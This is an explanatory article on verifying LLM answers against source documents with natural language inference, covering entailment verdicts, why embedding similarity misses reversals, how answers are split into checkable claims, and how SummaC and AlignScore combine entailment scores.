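# Checking a language model's answer against its source documents with entailment tests and indirect questions

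## What it means for an answer to agree with its sources

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer questions from documents. A user may paste in a contract or a report, or a search step may fetch passages and add them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The documents make a good answer more likely, but the model can still add a detail that no passage contains or reverse a passage's meaning. A person or another program then has to decide whether the answer follows from the documents.

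That decision first requires a definition of agreement. The usual definition comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text implies another, rules it out, or leaves it open. For example, a source might consist of this invented sentence: "Norvik sold its cheese unit to Halden Foods for $40 million in March 2024." Here are three answers to the question of what happened to the unit.

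| | Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Halden Foods bought the cheese unit from Norvik. | entailed |
| B | Norvik bought the cheese unit from Halden Foods. | contradicted |
| C | Norvik sold its cheese unit to Halden Foods and cut 200 jobs. | not supported |

### The three verdicts

In NLI, the premise is the text taken as given, and the hypothesis is the statement tested against it. When a checker tests an answer, the premise is the source and the hypothesis is a claim, which is one statement from the answer that can be tested on its own.

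A claim is *entailed* if the source implies it. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini set the working standard, which is looser than strict logic, in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* credits Dagan and colleagues with the definition that a text T entails a hypothesis H if "a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true". Ordinary background knowledge counts, so A passes because English speakers know that a sale by one party is a purchase by the other. Very probable inferences also count, so "Halden Foods paid $40 million" would normally pass, although part of the price could in theory have stayed unpaid.

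The source must also support the whole hypothesis, so C fails even though the source supports its first half. This is one reason to split an answer into claims before testing it. Entailment runs in only one direction. The source entails "Norvik sold a business in 2024", but that sentence does not entail the source, because it omits the buyer and the price.

A claim is *contradicted* if the source rules it out. Strict logic would make this verdict rare, because B and the source could both be true if Norvik had bought the unit from Halden at some other time. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) counts it as a contradiction when one sentence has Sally selling a boat to John and another has John selling a boat to Sally, even though both could be true. The paper treats two sentences as contradictory if they are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously",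 and assumes that both describe the same event unless something indicates otherwise.

Whether two sentences contradict each other can depend on that assumption. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, give the example of one sentence saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and another saying that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same boat, and are unrelated otherwise. If every pair of sentences were assumed to describe the same event, a sentence about a court appointment would contradict one about somebody's lunch. The assumption is safer when the claim comes from an answer that is supposed to report the source, because the two usually concern the same event. Even so, the verdict depends on the whole source. If a later paragraph recorded that Norvik had acquired the unit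 from Halden in 2019, B would be entailed, and a checker that had read only the first sentence would get it wrong.

Everything else is *not supported*, which the NLI literature usually calls neutral. To collect examples of all three labels, Bowman and colleagues gave crowd workers a photo caption and asked for one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. When other workers labelled a sample of the pairs, they agreed least about neutral. Fleiss's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and reaches 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.60 for neutral, 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) reports, to its authors' surprise, that annotators also applied the labels consistently to more complex texts than captions, including government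 documents and fiction.

Some checkers merge the last two verdicts into a single "not entailed", so the reader can't tell which one applies. The difference matters because a reader can check C by looking for a second document that mentions job cuts, whereas B needs correcting regardless of what other documents turn up.

### Faithful is not the same as true

All three verdicts compare an answer only with its source. Suppose the source gives the price as $40 million, but the real price was $45 million. An answer that gives $40 million is faithful, meaning that the source entails it, but it is false. The source contradicts an answer that gives $45 million, even though that answer is true. C may also be true.

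A summary can be true without being supported by its source, and how often that happens depends on who wrote it. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had three annotators examine one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Each article had four summaries by machines and one by a journalist. They counted a summary as unfaithful only if all three annotators had marked the same word as unsupported, so their rates of unfaithfulness are probably too low. The best system's summaries were faithful 26.9% of the time, or 34.7% if summaries with true additions are included. The journalists' summaries were no more faithful, since 76.9% of them contained something the article did not support. Maynez and colleagues presumed those summaries factual because journalists draw on what they know about a story, but the best system's additions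 were wrong more than 90% of the time.

Those systems are old, but the pattern persists in current products. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, split web-search answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek into claims and tested whether any page returned by the search entailed each claim. At least 15 to 20% of the claims were not entailed by any returned page. A language model also graded the claims for factual accuracy on a five-point scale. ChatGPT's claims averaged 3.47 when the citation beside them supported them, while claims without any support scored lowest, at 2.84. Human raters came within one point of the model's grade only 67 to 77% of the time, so the size of the gap is uncertain. An unsupported claim deserves more suspicion than a supported one, but lack of support alone does not show that it is false.

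Whether an answer may include true statements that its sources don't support is a policy question. Maynez and colleagues would allow them in a summary. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) instead bases its evaluation on whether an identified source supports what the model wrote. The second approach seems the right default for a tool that is supposed to answer from a company's contracts or a patient's file, because the user has no other way to trace a statement to its origin.

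### Why shared words and similar vectors cannot define agreement

The simplest way to compare two texts is to count the words they share. One common measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of distinct words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. The Norvik source has 14 words. A has 8, of which 5 also occur in the source, so its score is 5/17, or 0.29. B uses the same words as A in a different order, so it also scores 0.29. C scores 8/18, or 0.44, the highest of the three. A fourth answer, "Halden Foods sold its cheese unit to Norvik for $40 million in March 2024", gets the maximum score of 1 even though it reverses the buyer and the seller.

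In practice, wording still dominates embedding similarity, although the method was meant to compare meaning. A model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how close they are, with 1 for vectors that point the same way. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.96 for two sentences about Fulbright grants that differ only in the words "very well", and negating one of them raises the cosine to 0.98.

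Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found the same weakness in a working product. The product had a guard that was supposed to flag a rewritten instruction whose meaning had changed, which it did when the cosine similarity to the original fell below 0.60. Frias tested the guard on 56 rewrites that broke the meaning and 15 that were faithful, and it passed them all. None of the 56 scored below 0.832, and one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" scored 0.9608.

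Frias's explanation is that people usually reverse a sentence by changing one word, but can replace nearly all of its words when they restate it faithfully. In the test material, natural reversals had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full faithful restatements about 0.06. A similarity score will therefore tend to be higher for the reversal.

Cosine and Jaccard similarity also have a more basic problem that a better embedding model would not fix. They give the same score whichever text comes first, whereas entailment has a direction. They also place every pair on a single scale from unlike to alike, with no separate category for a claim that is close to the source because it denies what the source asserts. Stronger checkers can wrongly accept B too, because of how they use word order.

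### Recall, false positives and AUROC

Comparing checkers requires a few measures of error. For example, a checker might be given 100 claims, of which 20 are unfaithful (contradicted or not supported) and 80 are faithful. It might flag 15 of the unfaithful claims and 8 of the faithful ones.

- Its *recall* is 15/20, or 75%: the share of unfaithful claims that it flags.
- Its *false positive rate* is 8/80, or 10%: the share of faithful claims that it wrongly flags.

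A checker can reach 100% recall just by flagging everything, or a false positive rate of zero just by flagging nothing.

Most checkers produce a score, and the user picks the threshold above which a claim is flagged. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the score without a chosen threshold. It is the chance that a random unfaithful claim scores higher than a random faithful one. If two unfaithful claims score 0.9 and 0.4, and three faithful ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair an unfaithful claim with a faithful one. The unfaithful claim scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means that the score ranks claims backwards.

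*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) shows that recall alone can mislead. Sinha set thresholds so that each method would catch about 95% of hallucinated answers, those that the retrieved documents did not support. On HaluEval, a collection of errors written by ChatGPT, embedding similarity reached that recall but also flagged every faithful answer. GPT-4o-mini, a small general language model asked to judge the same kind of answer, wrongly flagged only 7% of faithful answers but caught only 67% of hallucinated ones. It still compares favourably, since Sinha estimates that the embedding-based method would wrongly flag about 78% of faithful answers even at that lower recall.

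Sinha also tested artificial errors, made by swapping in the answer to a different question. A mix of similarity and NLI scores caught 96% of them with no false positives, so a checker's record on easy fakes is poor evidence about real mistakes. An NLI classifier used alone did as badly on HaluEval as the embeddings did. Entailment is the right definition of agreement, but a given model's estimate of it can be inaccurate, and much depends on how the classifier scores a claim.

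Frias found that embeddings do carry some information about reversals. When reversals and paraphrases had the same word overlap with the original, the two best embedding models told them apart with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. With the word overlap found in natural writing, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 comparisons. Each comparison used only ten pairs of each kind, all from one researcher's project, so the exact values could easily change.

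### From entailment contests to graded health answers

The approach is about twenty years old. The PASCAL organisers wanted one test for a skill that question answering, translation and summarisation all needed. A system answering "What does Peugeot manufacture?", for instance, must infer from a report of a visit to Peugeot's car factory that Peugeot makes cars. The test had 800 pairs, half of them entailed. Most systems got between 50 and 60% right, and a simple word-overlap program scored 56.8%.

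That first contest had only two labels. A pilot task in the third contest added contradiction as a third label, and de Marneffe and colleagues studied contradiction in detail. Bowman and colleagues then supplied 570,152 labelled pairs, enough to train neural networks on the three-way task.

Around 2020, researchers applied these classifiers to machine-written summaries. Maynez and colleagues found that an entailment score had a correlation of 0.43 with human judgments of faithfulness, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for ROUGE, a standard measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. They also warned that the entailment score is easy to game, because a summary that copies the article's first sentence is always entailed. Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, list other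 methods from those years, including FactCC, a trained consistency classifier, and FEQA and QAGS, which compare answers based on the source with answers to the same questions based on the summary.

In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) test current AI agents on medical questions. They split each agent's conclusion into single facts and label each fact as supported, contradicted or not supported by a Cochrane review, an expert survey of the evidence on that question. In runs where the agents could not open the review, the verdicts measure agreement with a trusted reference that stands in for the truth.

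The labelling is hard even for specialists. Two doctors spent about six minutes on each fact and agreed on 69% of them. After a third doctor settled the disputes, 54 of the 129 facts were labelled supported, 19 contradicted and 56 not supported. A language model then graded the rest. It agreed with each doctor about as often as the doctors agreed with each other. Depending on the system, between 44.8 and 84.0% of conclusions contained at least one contradicted fact. The rate was 50.8% for OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians that could access the reviews online.

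Grading errors can inflate these headline rates because a conclusion can contain dozens of facts. If a grader wrongly marked just 2% of facts as contradicted, and its mistakes were independent, about 45% of flawless 30-fact conclusions would appear to contain a contradiction. But the errors that Jung and colleagues describe are real. Common ones included inverted treatment effects, where the agent had the right treatment and outcome but got the direction wrong, much as answer B does with Norvik and Halden.

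## Splitting the answer into claims that can be checked

A checker can give one verdict on the whole answer, or a separate verdict on each sentence or each fact. Larger units keep more context and need fewer calls to the verifier, the model that gives the verdict, but smaller units show more precisely where an error is.

One verdict is enough for an answer of a sentence or two, but in a long answer a wrong detail is easy to miss among dozens of correct ones. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on long answers from Microsoft Copilot. One method split each answer into only 1.7 pieces on average, caught 8% of the unsupported answers and wrongly flagged 6% of the supported ones. The paper's own method split each answer into about 31 claims, caught 50% and wrongly flagged 39%. The two methods used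 different verifiers, so splitting may not explain the whole difference. The finer method mostly flagged more answers of both kinds, and was only a little better at telling supported answers from unsupported ones.

A single sentence can mix supported facts with unsupported ones, so sentences are an imperfect unit to check, even if they are the obvious compromise. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 4.4 facts per sentence in ChatGPT biographies, with 40% of the sentences mixed in this way.

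### FActScore and the single fact

That finding was the case for scoring facts one at a time. FActScore breaks a text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and reports the share that a chosen source supports. For a text *y*:

f(y) = (facts in *y* that the source supports) / (all facts in *y*)

A model's FActScore is the percentage of atomic facts in a response that the source supports, averaged over the prompts the model answers. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. A language model proposed the atomic facts, human annotators corrected them, and other annotators compared each fact with Wikipedia. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. Facts near the end of a biography were wrong more often than facts near the beginning, so checking only the opening will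 overstate a biography's accuracy.

The score relies on the assumptions that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that the source does not contradict itself, and that every fact matters equally. The last assumption is the hardest to accept when checking a single answer. Suppose that, according to the source, Halden Foods bought Norvik's cheese unit for $40 million in March 2024, but an answer swaps the buyer and the seller. The price and date are still right, so two of the answer's three facts are supported and it scores 67%. The score also does not penalize omissions, so a model can raise it by writing less.

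Min and colleagues automated the procedure, and the best variant for each system came within two percentage points of the human scores. These scores are averages over many biographies, in which wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts cancel out. For ChatGPT, the variant that came closest to the human score was worse at judging individual facts than another variant whose errors mostly went one way. Checking whether a particular answer is sound requires accuracy on individual facts.

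Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York can yield not only one claim per state but also the claim "California exists". Such trivial claims are nearly always supported, so they raise the score. Magomere and colleagues ran FActScore's splitting prompt on a small Llama model and got 23 claims per text, compared with 8 from their own method. Annotators found that many of the extra claims overlapped.

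### From a sentence to a claim

This invented answer about the Norvik deal shows the steps: "Halden Foods bought Norvik's cheese unit in March 2024. That month it also made a generous promise to keep all 300 workers if sales held up." The second sentence takes the most work to split into claims that can be checked.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Drop the opinion | That month it also promised to keep all 300 workers if sales held up. |
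| Resolve the references | That month Halden Foods also promised to keep all 300 workers of the cheese unit if sales held up. |
| Restore the date | In March 2024 Halden Foods promised to keep all 300 workers of the cheese unit if sales held up. |
| Extract the facts | (1) The cheese unit had 300 workers. (2) In March 2024 Halden Foods promised to keep all the cheese unit's workers if sales held up. |

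The second claim has to keep the condition. Without it, the claim would be stronger than the answer, and a source that reports a conditional promise would not support it. The checker would then flag an error that the splitting step introduced.

Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, uses a language model for each step, in roughly this order. It first keeps only the content that someone could verify. Then it looks for ambiguity, such as a "they" or a "next year" with no clear reference, and judges whether readers of the question and the surrounding text would agree on one meaning. If they would, it rewrites the sentence, and if not, it discards the whole sentence, even if parts of it were clear. Finally, it extracts claims from the remaining sentences. Discarding makes sense when the aim is a set of reliable claims, but the user still sees the discarded sentences in the answer, so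 a checking tool should list them as unchecked.

Opinions need a similar decision. Claimify leaves them out because no evidence could settle them. *ContextCheck* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts an added value judgment as a hallucination, for example when an answer calls a decision wise and fair and the document does not. If the answer is supposed to report only what the source contains, *ContextCheck*'s rule is better, because the model added the judgment. Under either rule, an opinion that the answer attributes to somebody is an ordinary claim. If the answer says analysts called the price low, the source can show whether they did.

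Splitting an answer into claims can mistakenly add or lose content. Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three earlier methods on both errors, using 396 Copilot answers and GPT-4o as the judge.

| Method | Claims that the original text entails | Checkable details that the claims cover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |

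About one in nine of DnD's claims did not follow from the text they came from. If a verifier rejects such a claim, the splitter's error is counted as an error in the answer. VeriScore almost never added anything to the text, but it missed nearly half of the details, and a verifier can't catch an error in a detail that no claim includes. The judge was fairly reliable at deciding whether a claim followed from the text, and its verdicts differed from the researchers' on 5 of 80 claims.

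### How much context to put back

A claim has to make sense on its own if the verifier sees nothing else from the answer. Replacing "she" with a name is often enough, but not when two people share the name. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) tested 726 claims from biographies of people with namesakes. They counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label and rested on the document about the right person. Accuracy was 68.7% with the original atomic facts and 73.4 to 76.2% with three ways of rewriting them to stand alone. Accuracy on unsupported claims stayed low, rising from 22.4% to 38.8% at best.

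Each detail added to a claim for context is one more thing the source has to support. In an example from Gunjal and Durrett, "The album was released in 2018" becomes a claim about the compilation album "Blackpink in Your Area". If the source includes the date but not the fact that the album is a compilation, the rewritten claim fails even though the date is right. Gunjal and Durrett checked claims by hand and found unnecessary additions that could hide the location of an error in 1.7% of claims under one rewriting method and 9.6% under another. They recommend "molecular" facts, which add just enough context to make the claim's meaning unambiguous.

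Their method lets the model use its general knowledge to decide which names are ambiguous. Metropolitansky and Larson object that this can introduce errors, which matter more when the answer is checked against a fixed source. Any added detail should come from the answer or the user's question, because otherwise the checker tests a claim that isn't in the answer. Claimify puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so a reviewer can see which words the splitter added.

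### How a split can destroy a relation

An answer might contain the sentence "Halden sued Norvik after Norvik cancelled the sale." The obvious way to split it gives two claims, "Halden sued Norvik" and "Norvik cancelled the sale". If, in the source, Halden sued first and Norvik cancelled the sale in response, the source still entails both claims. The answer therefore passes, even though it reverses the order of events and suggests the wrong cause.

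Each claim follows from the sentence, so checking the claims one by one against the answer would not reveal what was lost in the split. If an answer entails a claim and the claim is wrong, the answer is wrong too. But to accept an answer because all its claims passed, the claims together must entail the answer. These two do not, because neither contains "after".

Keeping a third claim, "Halden sued Norvik after Norvik cancelled the sale", fixes this. It repeats the original sentence, but the two smaller claims still help show which part failed. Changing "after" to "because" would usually claim too much. If the user had asked why Halden sued, though, the answer would be offering the cancellation as the reason, and the claim should make that explicit. Pronouns can also cause errors. Given "Halden sued Norvik after it cancelled the sale", a splitter might replace "it" with "Halden", and the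 verifier would then judge a claim that the answer may not have made.

Several recent methods try to preserve such links. Magomere and colleagues have the model list causal, temporal, attribution and negation relations before it splits the sentence. Their trained splitter led to better verdicts than FActScore's prompt, with a macro F1 of 71.8 against 65.5. (F1 combines the share of a label's predictions that are right with the share of its true cases that are found, and macro F1 averages this over the labels.) The relation step may not explain this gain, because before training, the same model with the same prompt scored 69.2, slightly below the 69.8 of VeriScore's prompt, which has no such step.

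*TRUST Agents* (2026) describes a splitter that returns the claims along with a logical formula and a list of causal links. If splitting fails, it uses the whole claim. A formula such as "A and B" would not catch the error in the lawsuit example, since both parts are true. The causal link would help only if the checker tests it as a separate claim.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) stores a core fact and attaches its time, place, cause or other conditions as separate labels. For a sentence about France's population in 2026 without its overseas departments, the core is the population figure, and the year and the exclusion are labels. The verifier reads the core and labels together but marks which part is wrong, so an answer with the wrong year still gets credit for a correct figure. On long answers about varied subjects, a language model judged that the original text entailed 98.5%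 of these structured facts, compared with 92.9% for a method that allows only subject, relation and object.

A careful split can also expose a wrong relation that a verifier would otherwise miss. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives an example about APOE4, a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease. One claim lists two effects of the gene in neurons and adds that it delays the degeneration of certain cells. In an altered version, the gene causes the degeneration instead. The verifier accepted both versions when it checked each one whole, presumably because the two correct effects outweighed one changed word. It rejected the altered version once the statement about degeneration was split into its own claim.

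### Short answers

Some answers are too short to split. The answer to "Who bought Norvik's cheese unit?" may be just "Halden Foods". A source cannot entail a name, because a name is neither true nor false. An NLI model will still return a score, but the score may mostly reflect that the name appears in the source. "Norvik" appears there too, so that wrong answer could also score well. Combining the answer with its question gives "The buyer was Halden Foods" or, better, "The buyer of Norvik's cheese unit was Halden Foods". The source entails that statement and contradicts the version that names Norvik as the buyer.

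Converting a short answer into a full statement can carry over a mistake from the question. If a user asks why Halden sold the unit to Norvik and the model replies "To raise cash", the full statement is "Halden sold the unit to Norvik to raise cash". The source contradicts this statement, and the checker is right to flag it because the model accepted a false premise. Checking the premise as a separate claim ("Halden sold the unit to Norvik") would show the user that the mistake came from the question.

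An alternative is to leave the answer as it is and give the question to the verifier. *Benchmarking Query-Conditioned Natural Language Inference* (Canby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a version of NLI with three inputs: a premise, a hypothesis and a query that specifies which aspect of them to compare. "Jack is working in the park" and "Jack is sleeping in the park" normally contradict each other, but for the query "Where is Jack?" the first entails the second.

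They tested five GPT and Gemini models, now dated, on four sets of document pairs. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct verdicts for each label, averaged across the labels. Guessing gives 0.5. On biographies, with about 28 queries for each pair of documents, the average was 0.80 with the query and 0.59 without it. On answers generated from retrieved passages, the query helped less, raising the average from 0.68 to 0.73, because the whole answer already addressed the question. The labels contain errors. In small samples, the researchers agreed with 76 to 94% of them.

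Canby and colleagues also tried answering the query from each document separately and comparing only the two short answers. This did worse, at 0.74 on the biographies and 0.59 on the generated answers. One reason is that two correct answers may be worded differently. If the query is who won a race, the answer from one document might be "Charlotte" and the answer from the other "the only girl in the class", and the phrases alone don't show that they describe the same person.

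A query limits the check to one aspect of the answer, which is useful but can let errors in other aspects go unnoticed. Checking "Where is Jack?" doesn't test whether he was asleep, so a long answer needs a query for every aspect that matters.

### Judging a sentence where it stands

ContextCheck avoids rewriting by giving the verifier the source, the sentence under test and all the sentences before it in the answer. The verifier labels only the sentence under test, using the earlier sentences to interpret it and only the source as evidence. For example, if an answer has introduced two phones and recommended "the former", the verifier can work out which phone "Its body is made of titanium" describes.

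Yin and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to do this and tested it on three sets of context-dependent sentences. They counted a verdict as correct only if the model also got a self-contained rewrite of the sentence right, which guards against lucky guesses. The table compares the macro F1 of the variant that outputs a label without written reasoning with that of the best other openly available verifier.

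| Test set | ContextCheck | Best rival | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast interviews | 91.4 | 80.1 | 11.3 |
| Council meetings | 92.2 | 79.7 | 12.5 |
| Answers from retrieved passages | 83.6 | 79.5 | 4.1 |

The headline gain of more than 10 points therefore holds for two of the three sets. On 14 standard sets of single sentences, where context matters less, the best ContextCheck variant averaged 73.5, compared with 72.8 for the closest competing method.

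The interview and meeting sets are also easier than real use. Yin and colleagues kept a sentence only if four language models agreed on its label, which removes the cases that are hard for capable models. They had people verify the labels, but that doesn't restore the removed sentences. The third set has human labels and shows the smallest gain.

The model kept most of its lead when the researchers trained and tested it without the preceding sentences as context. Its score on the council meetings fell from 92.2 to 88.6, still almost 9 points above the best rival. A likely reason for the lead is that its training data included summaries of the same kinds of interviews and meetings, labeled by three of the four models that later filtered the test.

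Including context takes little extra time, however. On the interview set, ContextCheck took 317 seconds, while a pipeline that first resolved pronouns and then ran another verifier took 340. Rewriting every sentence with a large model would double the number of model calls. The main drawback is that one label per sentence still can't describe a sentence that is only partly right.

### When splitting helps

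Splitting can lower accuracy even when the claims are good. Liu and colleagues compared three splitting methods with no splitting on ClearFacts, a set of short claims paired with evidence. With one large model as the verifier, checking each claim whole gave an F1 of 86.2, against 85.9 for the best splitting method. With a smaller model, the scores were 87.6 and 83.5. The errors caused by splitting were mostly false alarms, in which a supported claim failed because one of its pieces was rejected.

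Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, studied when splitting a claim helps to verify it. They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified and marked the passages that justified the label. A language model, Qwen3-14B, then judged whether each whole rumour was true or false, using prompts that contained different information.

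| What the model received | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, all the evidence repeated after each | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

Only the third arrangement was reliably better than leaving the rumour unsplit. Repeating all the evidence after each sub-claim made no clear difference here. On MMM-Fact, a larger fact-checking collection, using sub-claims with repeated evidence and no labels lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

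The gain in the third row is an upper limit because the model was given human verdicts on every sub-claim, which a working checker would have to produce itself. When Akhter and colleagues used labels predicted by Qwen instead, the score was 0.596 if each sub-claim had its own evidence and 0.434 if the evidence was repeated. Wrong labels did far more harm when the model had no specific passage to check them against. This is a reason for a checker that works from documents to find the relevant passage for each claim instead of attaching the whole source every time.

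Akhter and colleagues also argue that a verifier does less damage by leaving a sub-claim unverified than by labelling it wrongly. Their evidence is weak. A second model left 35% of sub-claims unverified, compared with 16% for Qwen, yet its labels led to almost the same final scores (0.584 and 0.442), and the differences were well within the variation between runs. The second model also correctly labelled only 4% of the false sub-claims, compared with 31% for Qwen.

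## Scoring a claim against the source with an entailment classifier

An NLI classifier is the smallest kind of verifier that can give all three verdicts on a claim. It is a language model, usually with a few hundred million parameters, trained on labelled pairs of texts, and it does not generate text. The checker gives it a passage from the source as the premise and a claim as the hypothesis, and it returns a score for each verdict. Checking a long answer against a long source produces hundreds of these results, and how the checker combines them can matter as much as which classifier it uses.

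### From two texts to three probabilities

The classifier takes the premise (the source passage) and the hypothesis (the claim) as one sequence with a separator between them, whereas an embedding model processes each text separately. The single sequence lets the classifier compare every word of the claim with every word of the passage, which it would need to do to detect that the buyer in one is the seller in the other.

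For each pair, the model computes a raw score for entailment (s_e), neutral (s_n) and contradiction (s_c). The softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1:

P(entailment) = exp(s_e) / [exp(s_e) + exp(s_n) + exp(s_c)]

The other two formulas have the same denominator. Raw scores of 3, 1 and 0, for instance, become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) warn in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* that these numbers are not calibrated, especially on texts unlike the training data. The source does not necessarily entail 84% of the claims that score 0.84.

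Long source documents are also a problem. In MultiNLI, a standard training set, the premises average 28 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the contracts on which Schuster and colleagues tested their model averaged about 2,400. Their model performed worse once the premise passed about 400 tokens. Many classifiers accept only 512 tokens, and if the program cuts off the rest, a claim whose evidence is on page 10 will look unsupported.

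A classifier can also miss an error when its input is long. In an example from *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), a classifier compared a three-sentence summary with a whole document. It returned 0.91 for entailment, although no sentence in the document supported the summary's last sentence.

### Combining the scores

Laban and colleagues therefore ran the classifier on every pair of one document sentence and one summary sentence. These are the entailment scores for the same example, with the highest score in each column added at the bottom:

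| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The highest score is the one that counts because a single supporting sentence is enough. If E(i, j) is the entailment score that source passage *i* gives claim *j*, then

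support(j) = max over i of E(i, j)

There are two common ways to get from the support for N claims to a score for the whole answer:

mean score = [support(1) + … + support(N)] / N

minimum score = min over j of support(j)

In the example, the mean is 0.67 and the minimum is 0.04.

The mean becomes less useful as answers get longer. If nine claims score 0.98 and one scores 0.04, the mean is 0.89, close to the score of a faithful answer. The minimum is 0.04, which fits the rule that an answer is faithful only if the source entails every claim. But with the minimum, one wrongly low score is enough to make a faithful answer look unfaithful. In *Explainable Hallucination through Natural Language Inference Mapping*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on five sets of news summaries and got a balanced accuracy of 75.8% with the mean and 62.9% with the minimum.

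Other formulas are variations on these. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) uses the geometric mean, the Nth root of the product of the N claims' scores, which one weak claim pulls down further than it does the ordinary mean. For the three supports above, it would be 0.34. *HalluScan* (2026) subtracts the ordinary mean from 1, so a high score signals a hallucination. To save time, it scores each claim only against the passage that an embedding model rates closest in meaning, but this can pick the wrong passage. Schuster and colleagues point out that a sentence saying that the truth of the claim will be discussed later would be very similar to the claim but would be no evidence for it.

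Someone checking a single answer has little reason to reduce it to one number. The bottom row of the table shows that the third sentence needs attention, which can't be seen from 0.67 or 0.04 alone.

### SummaC and AlignScore

Laban and colleagues use the name SummaC-ZS for the method of taking the maximum and then the mean. ZS stands for "zero-shot", because the method needs no training beyond the classifier's own. Since one outlier can determine a maximum, they also built SummaC-Conv, which uses every score in the column. It counts the scores in each of 50 equal ranges, then combines the counts into one score using 50 weights learned from 10,000 artificial examples. With five ranges instead of 50, the counts for the first column in the example would be 2, 0, 1, 0, 1.

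On six collections of machine-written summaries, SummaC-ZS reached a balanced accuracy of 72.1% and SummaC-Conv reached 74.4%. A classifier applied to each whole document and its whole summary reached 61.3%. The best earlier method, which posed questions and compared the answers, reached 69.4%.

Laban and colleagues attribute the improvement to the smaller units, but their tests show that the benefit depends on the classifier. With a classifier trained only on MultiNLI, going from whole texts to single sentences raised the accuracy of SummaC-ZS from 56.4% to 70.3%. With one also trained on VitaminC, a dataset that includes contrasting pairs of nearly identical texts, whole texts and single sentences both scored 72.1%. Comparing single document sentences with a whole summary lowered this to 68.4%, since one sentence can rarely support everything in a summary. A passage should therefore be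 at least as long as the claim, but it can be longer than one sentence if the classifier is well trained.

AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues published in 2023, kept the formula but changed the classifier. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) explains that AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the answer into sentences, takes the best chunk score for each sentence, and averages those scores. Zha and colleagues trained the model on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including question answering, paraphrase and fact verification as well as NLI.

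The broader training seems to have helped most with subtle errors. On SummEdits, a collection of summaries into which GPT-3.5 inserted mistakes, Wang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.806 for AlignScore and 0.596 for SummaC-Conv. On five of SummaC's own collections, the two were close, at 0.829 and 0.805.

AlignScore also made mistakes with small changes to names and numbers. A claim about Napoleon's wife still scored 0.965 after Wang and colleagues changed "Marie Louise" to "Mari Louze". Another claim fell from 0.981 to 0.021 when "2,000 ft" became "2000 ft". They removed poor data, added examples with altered names and numbers, and trained their own version on about a tenth as many examples. This raised the average AUROC over four benchmarks from 0.796 to 0.831. Their version also used a newer base model, but the smaller, cleaner training set gave slightly better results even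 with AlignScore's original base model.

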